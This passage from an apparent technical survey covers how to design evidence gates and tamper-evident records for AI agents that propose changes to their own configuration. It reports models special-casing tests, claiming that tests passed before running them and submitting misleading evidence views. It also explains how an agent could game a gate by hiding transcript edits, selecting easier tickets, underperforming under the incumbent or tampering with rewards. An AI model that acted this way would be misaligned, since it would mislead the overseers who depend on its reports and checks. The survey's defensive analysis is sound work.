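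Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, claims that its records let an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator. Zhao and colleagues' argument implies that this can hold for entries that a checkpoint already covers, but not for events that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

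Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, separates 14 claims that a record might support, each with its own assumptions and limits. Eight of them matter most for a gate:

| Mechanism | What it can show about Proposal A | What must hold | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored test results match the recorded hash | The shop still has the results | Whether the results were right |
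| Outside anchor | The entry existed by a certain time | The anchor is independent | When the evaluator wrote the entry |
| Signature | A particular key signed the entry | Nobody else had the key | Whether the signer was honest |
| Recorded approval | Someone recorded an approval | The approver had the authority | Whether she understood the change |
| Links between entries | The evaluator declared a certain order | Gaps are visible | Whether other events happened in parallel |
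| Logger | An event passed through the logger | Nothing can bypass the logger silently | Whether the logger received everything relevant |
| Check for missing entries | The expected entries are there | Someone other than the agent defined what to expect | Events that nobody expected |
| Audit finding | An auditor compared certain records with a policy | The auditor read the policy correctly | Whether the shop complied overall |

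The other six concern matters such as which records someone judged relevant and how management responded to an audit. The model is one author's conceptual proposal, which he did not test on a running system.

For the check on missing entries, Brömme suggests a simple ratio:

*C* = *M* / *N*

*N* is the number of events that should have left a record, and *M* is the number that did. If the agent submitted 20 candidates and the record contains verdicts on 18, then *C* is 0.9. The count of 20 has to come from outside the record, such as from the installer's store of frozen candidates. If the owner counted only the recorded verdicts, she would find 18 out of 18 and miss the gap.

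An audit program can also be wrong or compromised, and its signed report is only another claim. Brömme recommends separate keys for the auditor and regular checks by people. He leaves open whether collecting further evidence about the audit would be worthwhile or would only raise the same problem for that evidence.

### Tests with altered records

In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) built a gate for coding agents that treats statements such as "tested" or "ready to merge" as unproven claims. The agent can move to the next stage only with fresh evidence tied to the current state of the source code, so a test result from before the last edit doesn't count. They tried 18 types of tampering on bundles of signed receipts, and the gate rejected every altered bundle. The gate does not protect against someone who has the local signing key, or against a receipt that was false to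 begin with.

The same paper has a much larger experiment with 9,240 trials, but that experiment tested the effect of an enforced review, not the integrity of the records. The researchers injected faults and counted how often the process made worse a situation in which the visible tests passed and the hidden tests failed:

| Process | Such cases out of 1,800 |
|---|---|
| Simple loop with a limited computing budget | 31 (1.7%) |
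| Reviewer whose verdict did not block progress | 14 (0.8%) |
| Reviewer whose approval the gate required | 2 (0.1%) |

The first and last rows differ by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.5). The setup in the middle row used about as much computing as the one in the last, which suggests that making the review binding helped beyond just adding a reviewer. All the trials came from 24 tasks and one model family, so even a large number of them is weak evidence of how the gate would do on other kinds of work.

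If an agent can edit the transcript that an evaluator reads, the evaluator may miss what the agent did. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) first demonstrated this problem with eight scripted agents that used no language model. Each agent worked in a sandbox and could edit its own transcript, while a signer on the host computer, outside the agent's reach, recorded every tool call. One script read a planted password, sent it out and then removed both calls from its transcript. A keyword program standing in for a judge missed the theft in the edited transcript but caught it in a copy stored outside the sandbox.

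The outside copy could catch the theft without a signature because the agent couldn't reach it. The signature protected the record from later changes by others. When Ghosh deleted four entries about the theft from the signed record and updated the list of file hashes to match, the record failed verification.

He then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same opportunity in 40 runs, half of which included a notice that a reviewer would read the transcript, with its location. The model never tampered with the transcript, so the 95% interval for its true tampering rate has an upper end of 8.8%. But no command in any run named the transcript's folder, and only one command listed hidden files. The model apparently didn't look for the transcript, so the runs show little about what it would do if it were trying to hide something.

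In five of the 40 runs, the model wrote a report saying its tests had passed when it had not yet run them. The signed record showed that the tests then failed. The model corrected all five reports before it finished, so the final reports alone would not have revealed the earlier false claims. The host's network counter also recorded an attempted connection, probably an automatic update check, that a language-model judge missed.

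The judge was better at recognising cheating in the code itself. In an earlier experiment, Ghosh used programming tasks whose visible tests contradicted the specification, so a program could pass only by cheating. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the host's records caught 27. Each wrongly flagged at most 5 of 202 honest runs. The agents had mostly written a special case for the faulty test. A model can recognise this from the code, but a rule that looks for certain strings may miss it. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record, since neither the judge nor the record can replace the other.

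Telling the model that it was being recorded also reduced cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks with no notice, and on 6 when "This session is recorded" was added to its instructions. An instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced the count to 1 without mentioning any observer, so fear of detection may not explain the notice's effect. In another experiment, the model also had a second command line, which its instructions falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks but never used that command line to write the cheats. These results come from one model on small programming tasks.

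### Whether a record is enough to reconstruct a decision

An unaltered record can still lack the information the owner needs. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, tested a system that keeps each decision about a cloud server in a single record. The record, which they call an Evidence Chain, holds the request, the circumstances, the policy, the evaluators' verdicts, the permission granted and the outcome. They generated 10,000 artificial requests in 50 runs of 200, then checked how often auditors could reconstruct the whole decision:

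| System | Decisions reconstructed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 99.9% |
| Full system without the Evidence Chain | 52.1% |
| Policy check before each action, with standing permissions | 58.7% |
| Ordinary permissions and audit logs | 23.0% |

The full system failed on nine requests, all because the researchers had deliberately deleted receipts from an outside service. Without the Evidence Chain, the auditors had to assemble the same information from separate logs. The result supports keeping the records of a decision together. It is not evidence for hash chains or signatures, because the ablation did not compare protected records with unprotected ones or test whether auditors could detect forged entries.

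The size of the difference also depends on how He and Yu counted success. In the main comparison, a reconstruction counted only if the auditors didn't have to match up logs by hand, which gives a single record a large advantage. An auditor willing to match them might have recovered more of the other decisions. He and Yu also wrote the artificial requests and chose the faults, so the percentages don't predict how often reconstruction would succeed in a real company.

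Records from real agents often have gaps. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored four existing traces on 12 items, such as the tools used, the exact model version and the identity of whoever scored the run. Each item counted as 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, and the score was the average. Two public traces scored 0.458, a log from a common evaluation tool scored 0.667, and an artificial trace written for the test scored 0.833. None had enough information to fully support a decision or met the conditions for replaying it under altered circumstances.

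The two public traces had the same score but different gaps. One, from a coding agent, did not identify an evaluator. The other, from a web research agent, had a verdict but an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. None of the three real traces identified the exact version of the model, so nobody could be sure of rerunning the same one. Four traces are too few to show how common these gaps are, and Solozobov chose the items and their equal weights himself. Two of the items came from the person or program doing the scoring, not from the trace. For a gate, the list of gaps is more useful than the average, because a missing candidate hash can make a record useless even if the other 11 items are complete.

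### Storage, privacy and keys

The decision records take little space. In He and Yu's system, the median record was 11.2 kilobytes, so 500 proposals a year would need less than 6 megabytes. Full transcripts of every test run take far more. Huang and Huang suggest recording only the hash of a large output. A hash is enough to check a copy of the output but not to recreate it, so the shop has to keep the output somewhere else for as long as it may want to repeat the evaluation.

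The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to Kainan and Hershman, this duty starts in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The shop's support agent may not count as high-risk. Six months would still be too short for an error budget that runs for the agent's whole life, because the evaluator has to know how many proposals came before.

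Keeping records intact can conflict with privacy, because the test tickets contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a customer may ask the shop to delete them. Removing a ticket from an ordinary hash chain would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and basing the chain on hashes of that content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, keeps the hashes, and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still passes the check, and the decision stays on record.

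A plain hash may still reveal personal data. Anyone who suspects that a hash came from a certain phone number can hash that number and compare, and a computer can quickly try every possible number. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this if the shop keeps the value secret and deletes it along with the data. Once tickets are deleted, however, nobody can rerun the gate's tests on them. The shop could replace personal details with invented ones before the test, so that the evaluator never needs the originals.

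The signing key needs as much protection as the gate. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, would keep both the key and the log store out of reach of any tool the agent can call. Their paper describes a design but reports no results from using it. Even with such a design, outsiders may have to trust the operator about where the key is. Ghosh acknowledges that his signed records don't prove that the key stayed on the host.

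A thief who steals a signing key can sign false entries from then on, but older entries can still be protected. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a method in which the logging computer regularly replaces its key with one derived from it and deletes the old key. The derivation can't be reversed, so a thief who takes today's key can't compute yesterday's or alter earlier entries undetected. Brömme also mentions threshold signatures, which require several people or machines to sign together. They reduce the danger from one dishonest key holder, but only if the participants are independent. In a small shop, the same employee may run the agent's server and the evaluator and hold every signing key, and the accountant's weekly email may then be the only protection against that employee.

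## When the agent chooses which evidence the evaluator sees

Even if the shop's records are intact and its evaluator is independent of the support agent, the evaluator can reach the wrong verdict on Proposal A if the agent chooses which test results to submit. The agent might run the new damage-report rule on ten batches of tickets and submit only the results from the batch that scored best. The tickets would be real, the scores correct and the hashes valid, so no check on the records would find anything wrong.

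### When showing only the best results helps

Economists have found that this kind of selection doesn't always hurt the evaluator. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) models an evaluator who must decide whether to adopt something, such as a treatment, without knowing its true quality. Someone who wants a favourable decision makes *k* observations and shows the evaluator the *n* highest. The evaluator knows this and allows for it. The paper compares her decisions with those she would make after seeing *n* random observations.

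The answer depends on how chance affects the results. Suppose the true gain is 0 for a useless change and 1 for a good one, and one batch of tickets measures the gain with a typical error of 1. The evaluator sees a single result and sets her pass mark so that 20% of useless changes pass. If she knows the agent is showing her the best of ten batches, she raises the pass mark to maintain that rate.

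| Type of error | Good changes accepted, one random batch | Good changes accepted, best of ten batches |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (the bell curve) | 56% | 82% |
| Exponential (only adds to the score, usually a little but sometimes a lot) | 54% | 46% |

With normal errors, large overestimates are rare, so the best of ten batches falls within a fairly narrow range, and a real gain is easier to detect than in a random batch. With exponential errors, large overestimates are more common, and the best results stay spread out. Because these errors never lower a score, any result below 1 proves that the change is useless. A random batch gives that proof for 63% of useless changes, but selecting the best of ten reduces this to 1%.

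Di Tillio and colleagues prove that when the evaluator sees only the highest of a known number *k* of results, a larger *k* helps her if the logarithm of −log *F* is concave and harms her if it is convex, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. For the Gumbel distribution, this expression is linear and *k* makes no difference. As *k* grows without limit, an evaluator facing normal errors learns the truth completely, while one facing exponential errors never does. If the evaluator instead sees only results above a fixed cutoff, she does worse even with normal errors.

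The benefit disappears if the evaluator doesn't know about the selection. If she treated the best of ten batches as a random one and kept her ordinary pass mark, 89% of useless changes would pass, for the same reason that the best of ten equal candidates looks like an improvement.

In another version of the model, the evaluator cannot see *k* but infers it from the resources the other party needs for each observation. The shop would find that difficult, because an extra test run may take the agent almost no resources. The evaluator could read the number directly from a log of every run, kept outside the agent's control.

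The theory also predicts that an agent free to submit any number of results will submit all of them. A suspicious evaluator assumes that missing results are bad, so the agent gains nothing by hiding them. But if a gate only applies a pass mark to the results it receives, withholding bad results can help the agent pass.

### Who decides when testing stops

An agent can influence the verdict even if it publishes every result. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study an informer, such as a drug company, that pays for research and decides when to stop. All its results are public. The informer benefits from approval whether the drug is good or bad, while the evaluator benefits only if it is good.

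Suppose a good change benefits the shop by 1 unit, a bad one harms it by 4, and half of the agent's proposals are good. The shop should accept a change once the probability that it is good reaches 80%, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. If the agent can test as much as it likes and choose when to submit, its best strategy is to test until the probability reaches exactly 80%, then submit.

Out of 200 proposals, all 100 good ones eventually reach that mark, and so do 25 of the bad ones. The shop gains 100 from the good changes and loses 25 × 4 = 100 from the bad ones. It does no better than if it had rejected everything, even though the evaluator saw every result and drew the right conclusion from it. The betting test described earlier would still limit how often a useless change passes. But the agent could still stop as soon as the evidence is barely sufficient, so the pass mark has to be high enough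 to make acceptance worthwhile.

Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement with two that give the evaluator more power. If she can keep asking for more research, she demands stronger evidence, but the informer, who pays for the research, gives up earlier on proposals that start badly. If she commits to a standard in advance, she chooses a more lenient one than she would insist on case by case, because a reachable standard encourages the informer to continue. Both sides are better off when she commits. When research is free and delay does no harm, committing also eliminates both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

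The ranking changes when research is expensive or slow, because the informer then abandons too many good proposals. Society may do better in that case by letting the informer decide when to submit, as in the first arrangement. But this result includes the informer's benefit from approval in society's total benefit. A drug company's profit arguably should be included, but the shop has no reason to value an accepted change for the agent's sake. For a gate, the case for fixing the pass mark in advance is therefore stronger than the case for leaving the timing to the agent.

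### Twelve views of the same data

The agent may also influence a verdict by choosing an evidence view, which is one of the permitted ways to summarise or sample the same data for the evaluator. In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) tested what happens when an agent can choose the view but can't change the data, the evaluator or its thresholds.

The task is to find equations that describe a physical process, such as a substance spreading out while a current carries it along. A fixed program, the verifier, compares simulated data with 92 combinations of mathematical terms. It can report that it has identified the equation, that the right equation is not on its list, or that the result is inconclusive.

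The verifier works from a summary of the simulation. Software samples the process at 7, 13 or 25 points in time and measures it against two, three, four or five wave-shaped curves called test functions. This gives twelve permitted views. Each view also receives a public score of 10 points for a definite verdict, plus a margin and minus a negligible charge for the number of samples. For an identification, the margin is at most 1. For a rejection of the whole list, it is

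ρ / 0.20 − 1, up to a maximum of 4

Here ρ is the relative error of the best-fitting equation on data that the verifier did not use to fit it. A larger mismatch therefore earns a higher score. In one case, the correct equation was on the list, and two of the views gave opposite verdicts:

| | 7 samples, 5 test functions | 25 samples, 2 test functions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error ρ | 0.953 | 0.006 |
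| Verdict | Right equation not on the list | Equation identified |
| Correct? | No | Yes |
| Public score | 13.77 | 10.87 |

The first score is 10 + 0.953/0.20 − 1, or about 13.77. The fastest of the five test functions goes through two and a half waves during the observation period, and seven samples are too few to follow it. The verifier treats the resulting numerical error as missing physics. Nine of the twelve views led to the correct equation, two were inconclusive, and only this one, which had the highest score, led to a wrong verdict.

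Oikonomou and Raonic call choosing such a view evidence-view gaming. When a program always chose the view with the highest score, the verdict was always to reject the list. That was wrong in 1,500 of 1,800 cases and correct only in the 300 where the researchers had left a necessary term off the list.

Much of that error rate comes from the scoring rule, which gives more points for rejections. When the researchers later varied the rule's two constants on a separate set of 180 cases with complete lists, the best settings reduced the errors from 180 to 13. The verifier's view of the evidence can also cause errors when no score or agent is involved. In another test with 600 complete lists and five test functions, the verifier wrongly rejected all 600 lists when it saw seven samples and 13 when it saw 25.

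### How the goal changed the choice

The researchers then let three Claude models choose the view. Each model saw a table of all twelve views, with their verdicts and scores, and picked one in a single reply. Only the wording of the goal changed. The table below gives the number of wrong verdicts in 180 cases where the correct equation was on the list.

| Model | Be accurate | Be decisive | Maximise the score | Report missing physics |
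|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 13 | 174 | 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 144 | 180 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 14 | 102 | 180 |

The models could often recognise the bad view. In separate prompts, Opus named the view with seven samples and five test functions as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. Of those 188 cases, it chose that view in 2 when the goal was accuracy and in 175 when the goal was to report missing physics.

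The instruction to maximise the score told the models to do exactly what produced the errors, so the errors are not evidence that the models meant to deceive anyone. Opus made the most errors under that instruction because it followed the score most closely. The instruction to report missing physics came close to stating the verdict. The more useful finding is that models able to spot weak evidence still submitted it when their goal favoured the result. All three models come from one developer, and none could decline to choose or ask for another view.

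### Requiring several views to agree

One remedy is to take the choice away from the agent and compare several views. Oikonomou and Raonic's rule gives a verdict only if, for at least one number of samples, the verdicts with two, three, four and five test functions all agree. A simpler remedy is to always use the view with 25 samples and five test functions. They tested both remedies on their main set of cases and on PDEBench, a public collection of physics simulations.

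| Rule | Main set (1,800): correct / wrong / no verdict | PDEBench (900): correct / wrong / no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 300 / 1,500 / 0 | 828 / 72 / 0 |
| Four views agree | 1,435 / 3 / 362 | 645 / 0 / 255 |
| Fixed fine view | 1,442 / 41 / 317 | 900 / 0 / 0 |

On the main set, requiring agreement prevented nearly all the errors and still produced a verdict in 80% of cases. The fixed view produced verdicts in slightly more cases but made 41 errors. On PDEBench, the fixed view made no errors, so requiring agreement only left more cases without a verdict.

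The errors on PDEBench were also of a different kind. Of the 72 wrong verdicts under the highest-score rule, 69 accepted an equation that lacked a necessary diffusion term. All 69 came from the view with 25 samples and two test functions, the same settings that gave the right answer in the earlier example. The wrong equations appeared to fit better, with a median error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0086 for the correct equations in the fine view. Neither the settings nor the reported fit would have given the evaluator a reason to reject the wrong equations.

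Agreement among the four views doesn't reveal an error they all share. The views are far from independent, because they use the same samples and the larger sets of test functions contain the smaller ones. In each of the three remaining errors on the main set, all four views with seven samples agreed on a wrong rejection.

The verifier's own quality matters even more. In a harder test with two-dimensional processes, the verifier was right only 57% of the time, even with noise-free, high-resolution data. Agreement gave 6,761 wrong verdicts in 15,000 cases, while the fixed view gave 1,322 and left more than half of the cases undecided. Agreement also did poorly when noise rose above the main experiments' maximum of 0.5%. At 5% noise, it was wrong in 155 of 240 cases, compared with 158 for a single view with 49 samples.

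The perfect result on PDEBench needs the same caution. Of the four planned tests on new material, it was the only one where the verifier had passed an accuracy check beforehand. A fixed view works well if someone has already shown that it is reliable for that kind of case.

### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

Another approach lets the agent choose its evidence and then adjusts for those choices. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed it for research agents that search for documents and write reports. If the first few documents support a claim, the agent may search for similar ones and stop before it finds any objections. Every citation in its report can be accurate even though the documents it read were one-sided.

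Their method estimates what the agent would have found if it had read every document in a fixed pool. Each of the *N* documents has a score *Y* between −1 (against the claim) and 1 (for it). Before the search, a model predicts each document's score from its visible features. The method starts with the average prediction for the whole pool, *m̄*, and corrects it with the documents the agent read:

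estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × sum of (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* *p*ₜ *s*ₜ)

*K* is the maximum number of search rounds, and *m*ₜ is the prediction for the document read in round *t*. *p*ₜ is the probability of choosing that document, and *s*ₜ is the probability that the search would reach round *t*. A document that the agent was unlikely to read gets more weight because it represents similar documents that the agent skipped.

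For example, suppose the shop has four test tickets. Proposal A improves two of them (+1 each) and spoils the other two (−1 each), so its true average effect is 0. The agent shows the evaluator one ticket, choosing each improved ticket with probability 0.4 and each spoiled one with probability 0.1. Without correction, the evaluator would see an average effect of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If all the predictions are 0, the correction turns an improved ticket into 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 and a spoiled one into −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The average is then

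0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0

The corrected estimate is right on average, but any single estimate is either 0.625 or −2.5, both far from the truth. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction, which makes the estimate more stable but no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

On 200 questions from medical reviews, the partial correction had the lowest average error, at 0.158, compared with 0.174 for the plain average of the documents read and 0.189 for the full correction. It also made the estimate less dependent on the order of the documents. Listing supporting documents first instead of opposing ones changed the plain average by 0.245 and the partially corrected estimate by 0.148.

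The average error fell much further, from 0.573 to 0.229, in a test with a public research agent on 36 debating questions. The predictions alone, without any of the documents the agent read, already gave an error of 0.240, so nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the whole pool rather than from correcting for selection. In a third test, with longer searches, a simpler method moved the plain average most of the way toward the average answer on earlier questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for the correction.

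The method also has requirements that most agents don't meet. The probability of selecting each piece of evidence must be known, so in the test with the public agent, Xiao and colleagues replaced its search tool with software that chose documents at random and recorded the probabilities. An agent that picks its own evidence produces no such record, and the evaluator could not trust probabilities that the agent reported about itself. Someone other than the agent must also define the pool of evidence, because otherwise the method would accurately estimate the average of a biased collection.

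If some documents have no chance of being selected, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. For example, if effects are measured from −1 to 1, the agent can never show a fifth of the tickets, and the rest have an average effect of 0.3, then the true average lies between 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44. The shop could still conclude that the change helps. But in a simulation where the search always picked the same documents, it could reach only 3.6% of the pool on average. The range always contained the true average, but it covered almost the whole scale.

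An evaluator that can control and record each ticket's odds of being selected can usually draw the tickets at random itself, which is simpler. Correcting for those odds is more useful when each test is expensive and targeted selection finds more faults than random selection.

### From scientific claims to an agent's own proposals

The experiments on evidence views and document searches concern scientific claims and research questions. None tested an agent that proposed a change to its own configuration, so the results may not apply to a gate on such changes.

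A gate's evaluator also works from a summary. The shop's test results depend on which tickets it includes, which period they come from, how often it repeats each run and what it counts as success. Suppose the gate accepts a change only if it fixes more tickets than it spoils and spoils no more than 5% of them. On 200 replayed tickets, Proposal A gives these invented results:

| Tickets included | Fixed | Spoiled | Verdict |
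|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tickets about late parcels | 15 | 1 (2%) | Accept |
| All 200 tickets | 16 | 12 (6%) | Reject |

Both rows are accurate, and the agent could justify showing the first because Proposal A is about late parcels. So showing a gate different views of the same results can reverse its decision, as it did with the verifier.

The agent also needs some idea of which view will favour it. The Claude models saw every verdict before they chose a view. A support agent that can replay tickets itself would know nearly as much. If the evaluator fixed the view before anyone ran the candidate, the agent could only guess whether that view would favour it.

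It is less certain that the agent would choose the favourable view. In the equation experiment, the goal and the score pushed toward rejection, whereas a proposer's goal would push toward acceptance. An instruction such as "show that this change works" is closer to "report missing physics" than to "be accurate", but none of these studies tested it on configuration changes. There were few errors under the accuracy goal, which suggests that the wording would matter. An agent can also select favourable evidence without a motive. If it wrote a change after studying late parcels, it may naturally submit tickets about late parcels.

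The experiment's error rates do not carry over to the shop, because they depend on one scoring rule and a small set of views. The shop also has no exact counterpart to the fixed fine view. In the equation experiment, more samples usually brought the calculation closer to a known answer. More tickets would reduce the effect of chance on the shop's results, but they would not show whether complaints or staff judgments are the better measure of good service. If the owner chooses the wrong fixed measure, the gate will make the same mistake with every proposal. Requiring several measures to agree would help if they go wrong for different reasons, but more proposals would end without a verdict, leaving the current configuration in place.

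The evaluator should therefore choose the tickets, measures and number of runs before it sees any results for the candidate. The agent can still suggest tickets, since it may know about problems that a random sample would miss. The gate could count those tickets against a candidate but never let them replace the fixed set. This follows the principle Oikonomou and Raonic draw from their results, that evidence chosen after its verdict is known cannot authorise a claim by itself. Even a random sample of past tickets reflects the agent's influence, because the agent's earlier decisions affected which tickets exist and what they contain.

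## When the agent's own behaviour produces the evidence

The support agent can affect the verdict without hiding or editing anything, even if the shop's evaluator chooses the tickets, the measures and the number of runs. The agent decides which customers to answer and which to pass to staff, what to ask, and when to close a case. The records therefore cover the work the agent did, which may differ from the work customers brought to the shop.

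### Easier tickets and a weaker incumbent

Suppose the agent resolves 70% of easy tickets and 30% of hard ones. If it handles equal numbers of each, its success rate is 50%. A new instruction then tells it to pass a ticket to staff whenever it is unsure, and 90% of the tickets it keeps are easy. Its success rate becomes

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

The agent is no better at either kind of ticket. If 100 easy and 100 hard tickets arrive in a month, and it keeps all the easy ones and 11 hard ones, it resolves about 73 tickets instead of 100. Staff have to answer the 89 hard tickets it passes on. Passing difficult tickets to staff may still be sensible, but the shop should then count the staff's time against the change.

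A change in the mix can also hide a real improvement:

| Version | Share of easy tickets | Success on easy tickets | Success on hard tickets | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Same skill, easier tickets | 90% | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Better at both kinds, harder tickets | 30% | 75% | 35% | 47% |

The evaluator can correct for the mix by calculating the success rates on easy and hard tickets separately and combining them in fixed proportions. With equal weights, the three versions score 50%, 50% and 55%. The correction makes the result less precise because the second version's record has few hard tickets left. For a sample of 100 tickets with 10 hard ones, the corrected rate has a typical error of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for an even sample. Someone other than the agent also has to label the tickets as easy or hard. Even then, the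 agent might keep only the simplest of the hard tickets.

A candidate can also pass because the incumbent performed below its ability. Suppose the incumbent can resolve 50% of tickets but resolves only 40% during the comparison. A candidate that resolves 48% then looks eight points better, although it is two points worse than what the incumbent can do. The courier's website may have been down while the incumbent ran, or the agent may have worked less carefully under the old instruction so that the new one would be adopted. The scores alone would not distinguish these two causes.

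The timing of proposals can also lower the baseline. An agent tends to propose changes after a bad month, and bad luck is usually part of the cause. If the evaluator uses that month as the baseline, even a useless change will probably appear to help. The forward trial has this weakness because it compares the failure rate in new sessions with the rate that prompted the rule.

### Paths from conduct to the decision

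A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where software learns to act in ways that raise a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it can affect. An agent has a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward.

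A gate has no reward, but its decision plays a similar part. The shop wants the agent to influence the decision along one path:

conduct → service to customers → evidence → decision

The examples above follow two other paths, and an unprotected gate would add a third:

- conduct → mix of tickets → evidence → decision
- conduct → incumbent's results → evidence → decision
- conduct → evaluator's rule → decision

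Everitt and colleagues call interference with the rule reward function tampering, and interference with the information it receives input tampering. Choosing easier tickets may not meet their strict definition of input tampering, which requires an improper change in how observations relate to the facts. It might only exploit a poorly chosen measure, but the evaluator has to deal with it either way.

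Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward rule initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the rule. Two other squares let the agent change the rule directly. An agent that simply maximises its reward changes the rule to reward both rocks and diamonds, then pushes both into the goal area.

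The paper analyses several remedies. The last column below applies them to the shop, which the paper does not discuss.

| Remedy | Arrow it removes | Closest counterpart in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each plan by the reward rule in force when the agent makes it | From later versions of the rule to the reward | Fix the pass marks before the agent writes its proposal |
| Use the rule that would have resulted had the agent followed a fixed, harmless policy | From the rule as the agent influenced it to the reward | Score both versions on the tickets that a fixed allocation would have given them |
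| Base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the situation | From distorted observations directly to the reward | None, unless the evaluator can read those beliefs reliably |
| Base the reward on the full history of actions and observations | None, but the rule can withhold reward after misconduct | Count the tickets that the agent passed on or closed early |

With the first remedy, an agent may avoid the user to prevent a correction to its rule if it takes into account that the corrected rule would change its later behaviour. In the grid, such an agent gathers rocks. An agent that ignores this effect when it plans doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. In both cases the analysis assumes, among other things, that the rule has no other effect on the world.

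A path in one of these diagrams does not prove that the agent will use it, although a missing path does show, under the stated assumptions, that an incentive is absent. The theory also concerns agents that maximise a reward, and the support agent may not have been trained to pass the gate. But repeated selection can have a similar effect. If the agent proposes many versions, and those that hand more of the hard tickets to staff score higher, the gate will keep them even if none was written for that purpose.

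### Approval for an action the agent did not take

A training method called decoupled approval removes the arrow from an action to the approval of that same action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed it for cases where an agent can interfere with every channel through which people give it feedback. In the simplest version, each round has five steps:

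1. The agent observes the current situation *s*.
2. It draws an action *a* from its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action. It then draws a second action *k*, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. It carries out *a*, which may interfere with the feedback.
4. A supervisor gives a score for how good *k* would have been in situation *s*. The agent receives this score, *d*, with any corruption that *a* caused.
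5. The training software makes *k* more or less likely according to *d*.

With θ for the policy's adjustable numbers, π for its probabilities and α for the size of each step, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α *d* ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

Changing θ in the direction of the last term, ∇ log π(*k* | *s*), makes *k* more likely. Ordinary approval training uses the same formula with *k* = *a*, so an action that inflates the feedback raises its own score.

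Suppose the support agent learns this way and has two kinds of reply. A careful reply deserves a score of 1. A manipulative reply deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever score comes next. If the agent sends each kind half the time, the average scores are:

| Reply | Deserved score | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |

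Ordinary training would teach the agent to manipulate. With decoupling, the extra points go equally to both kinds of query, so the careful reply still leads by one point.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Write the received score as *d* = δ + *c*, where δ is the deserved score of *k* and *c* is the corruption caused by *a*. Because the agent draws *a* and *k* independently, the corruption adds this to the average update:

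average of *c* × average of ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

The second average is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so raising one lowers others by the same total. On average, the policy changes as it would with uncorrupted feedback, but the corruption still makes individual updates noisier.

The proof requires accurate approval that accounts for an action's long-term consequences. The supervisor must judge an action that nobody carried out, which may be harder than judging a result. The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the approval for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this last assumption too strong for many real settings, since some actions might raise approval only for similar actions.

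In the example, suppose the manipulative reply adds 5 points only when the query is also manipulative. If the agent sends manipulative replies with probability *p*, a manipulative query scores 5*p* on average and a careful one scores 1. The manipulative query therefore scores higher when *p* is above 0.2. When *p* is below 0.2, training makes manipulation even rarer. Uesato and colleagues suggest that some protection might remain if such actions are rare enough, but they leave a proof to later work.

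The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving a block. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received differed from the feedback it deserved by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
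|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the drop in tampering came from using approval, even without decoupling. These agents chose whichever action had the best immediate approval, so they had no reason to create opportunities for tampering later. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate further, from 18% to 6%. An agent trained on secure rewards had the same low rate, presumably because it moved the blocks by accident. With Q-learning, a second learning method, decoupling reduced the rate from 26% to 12%.

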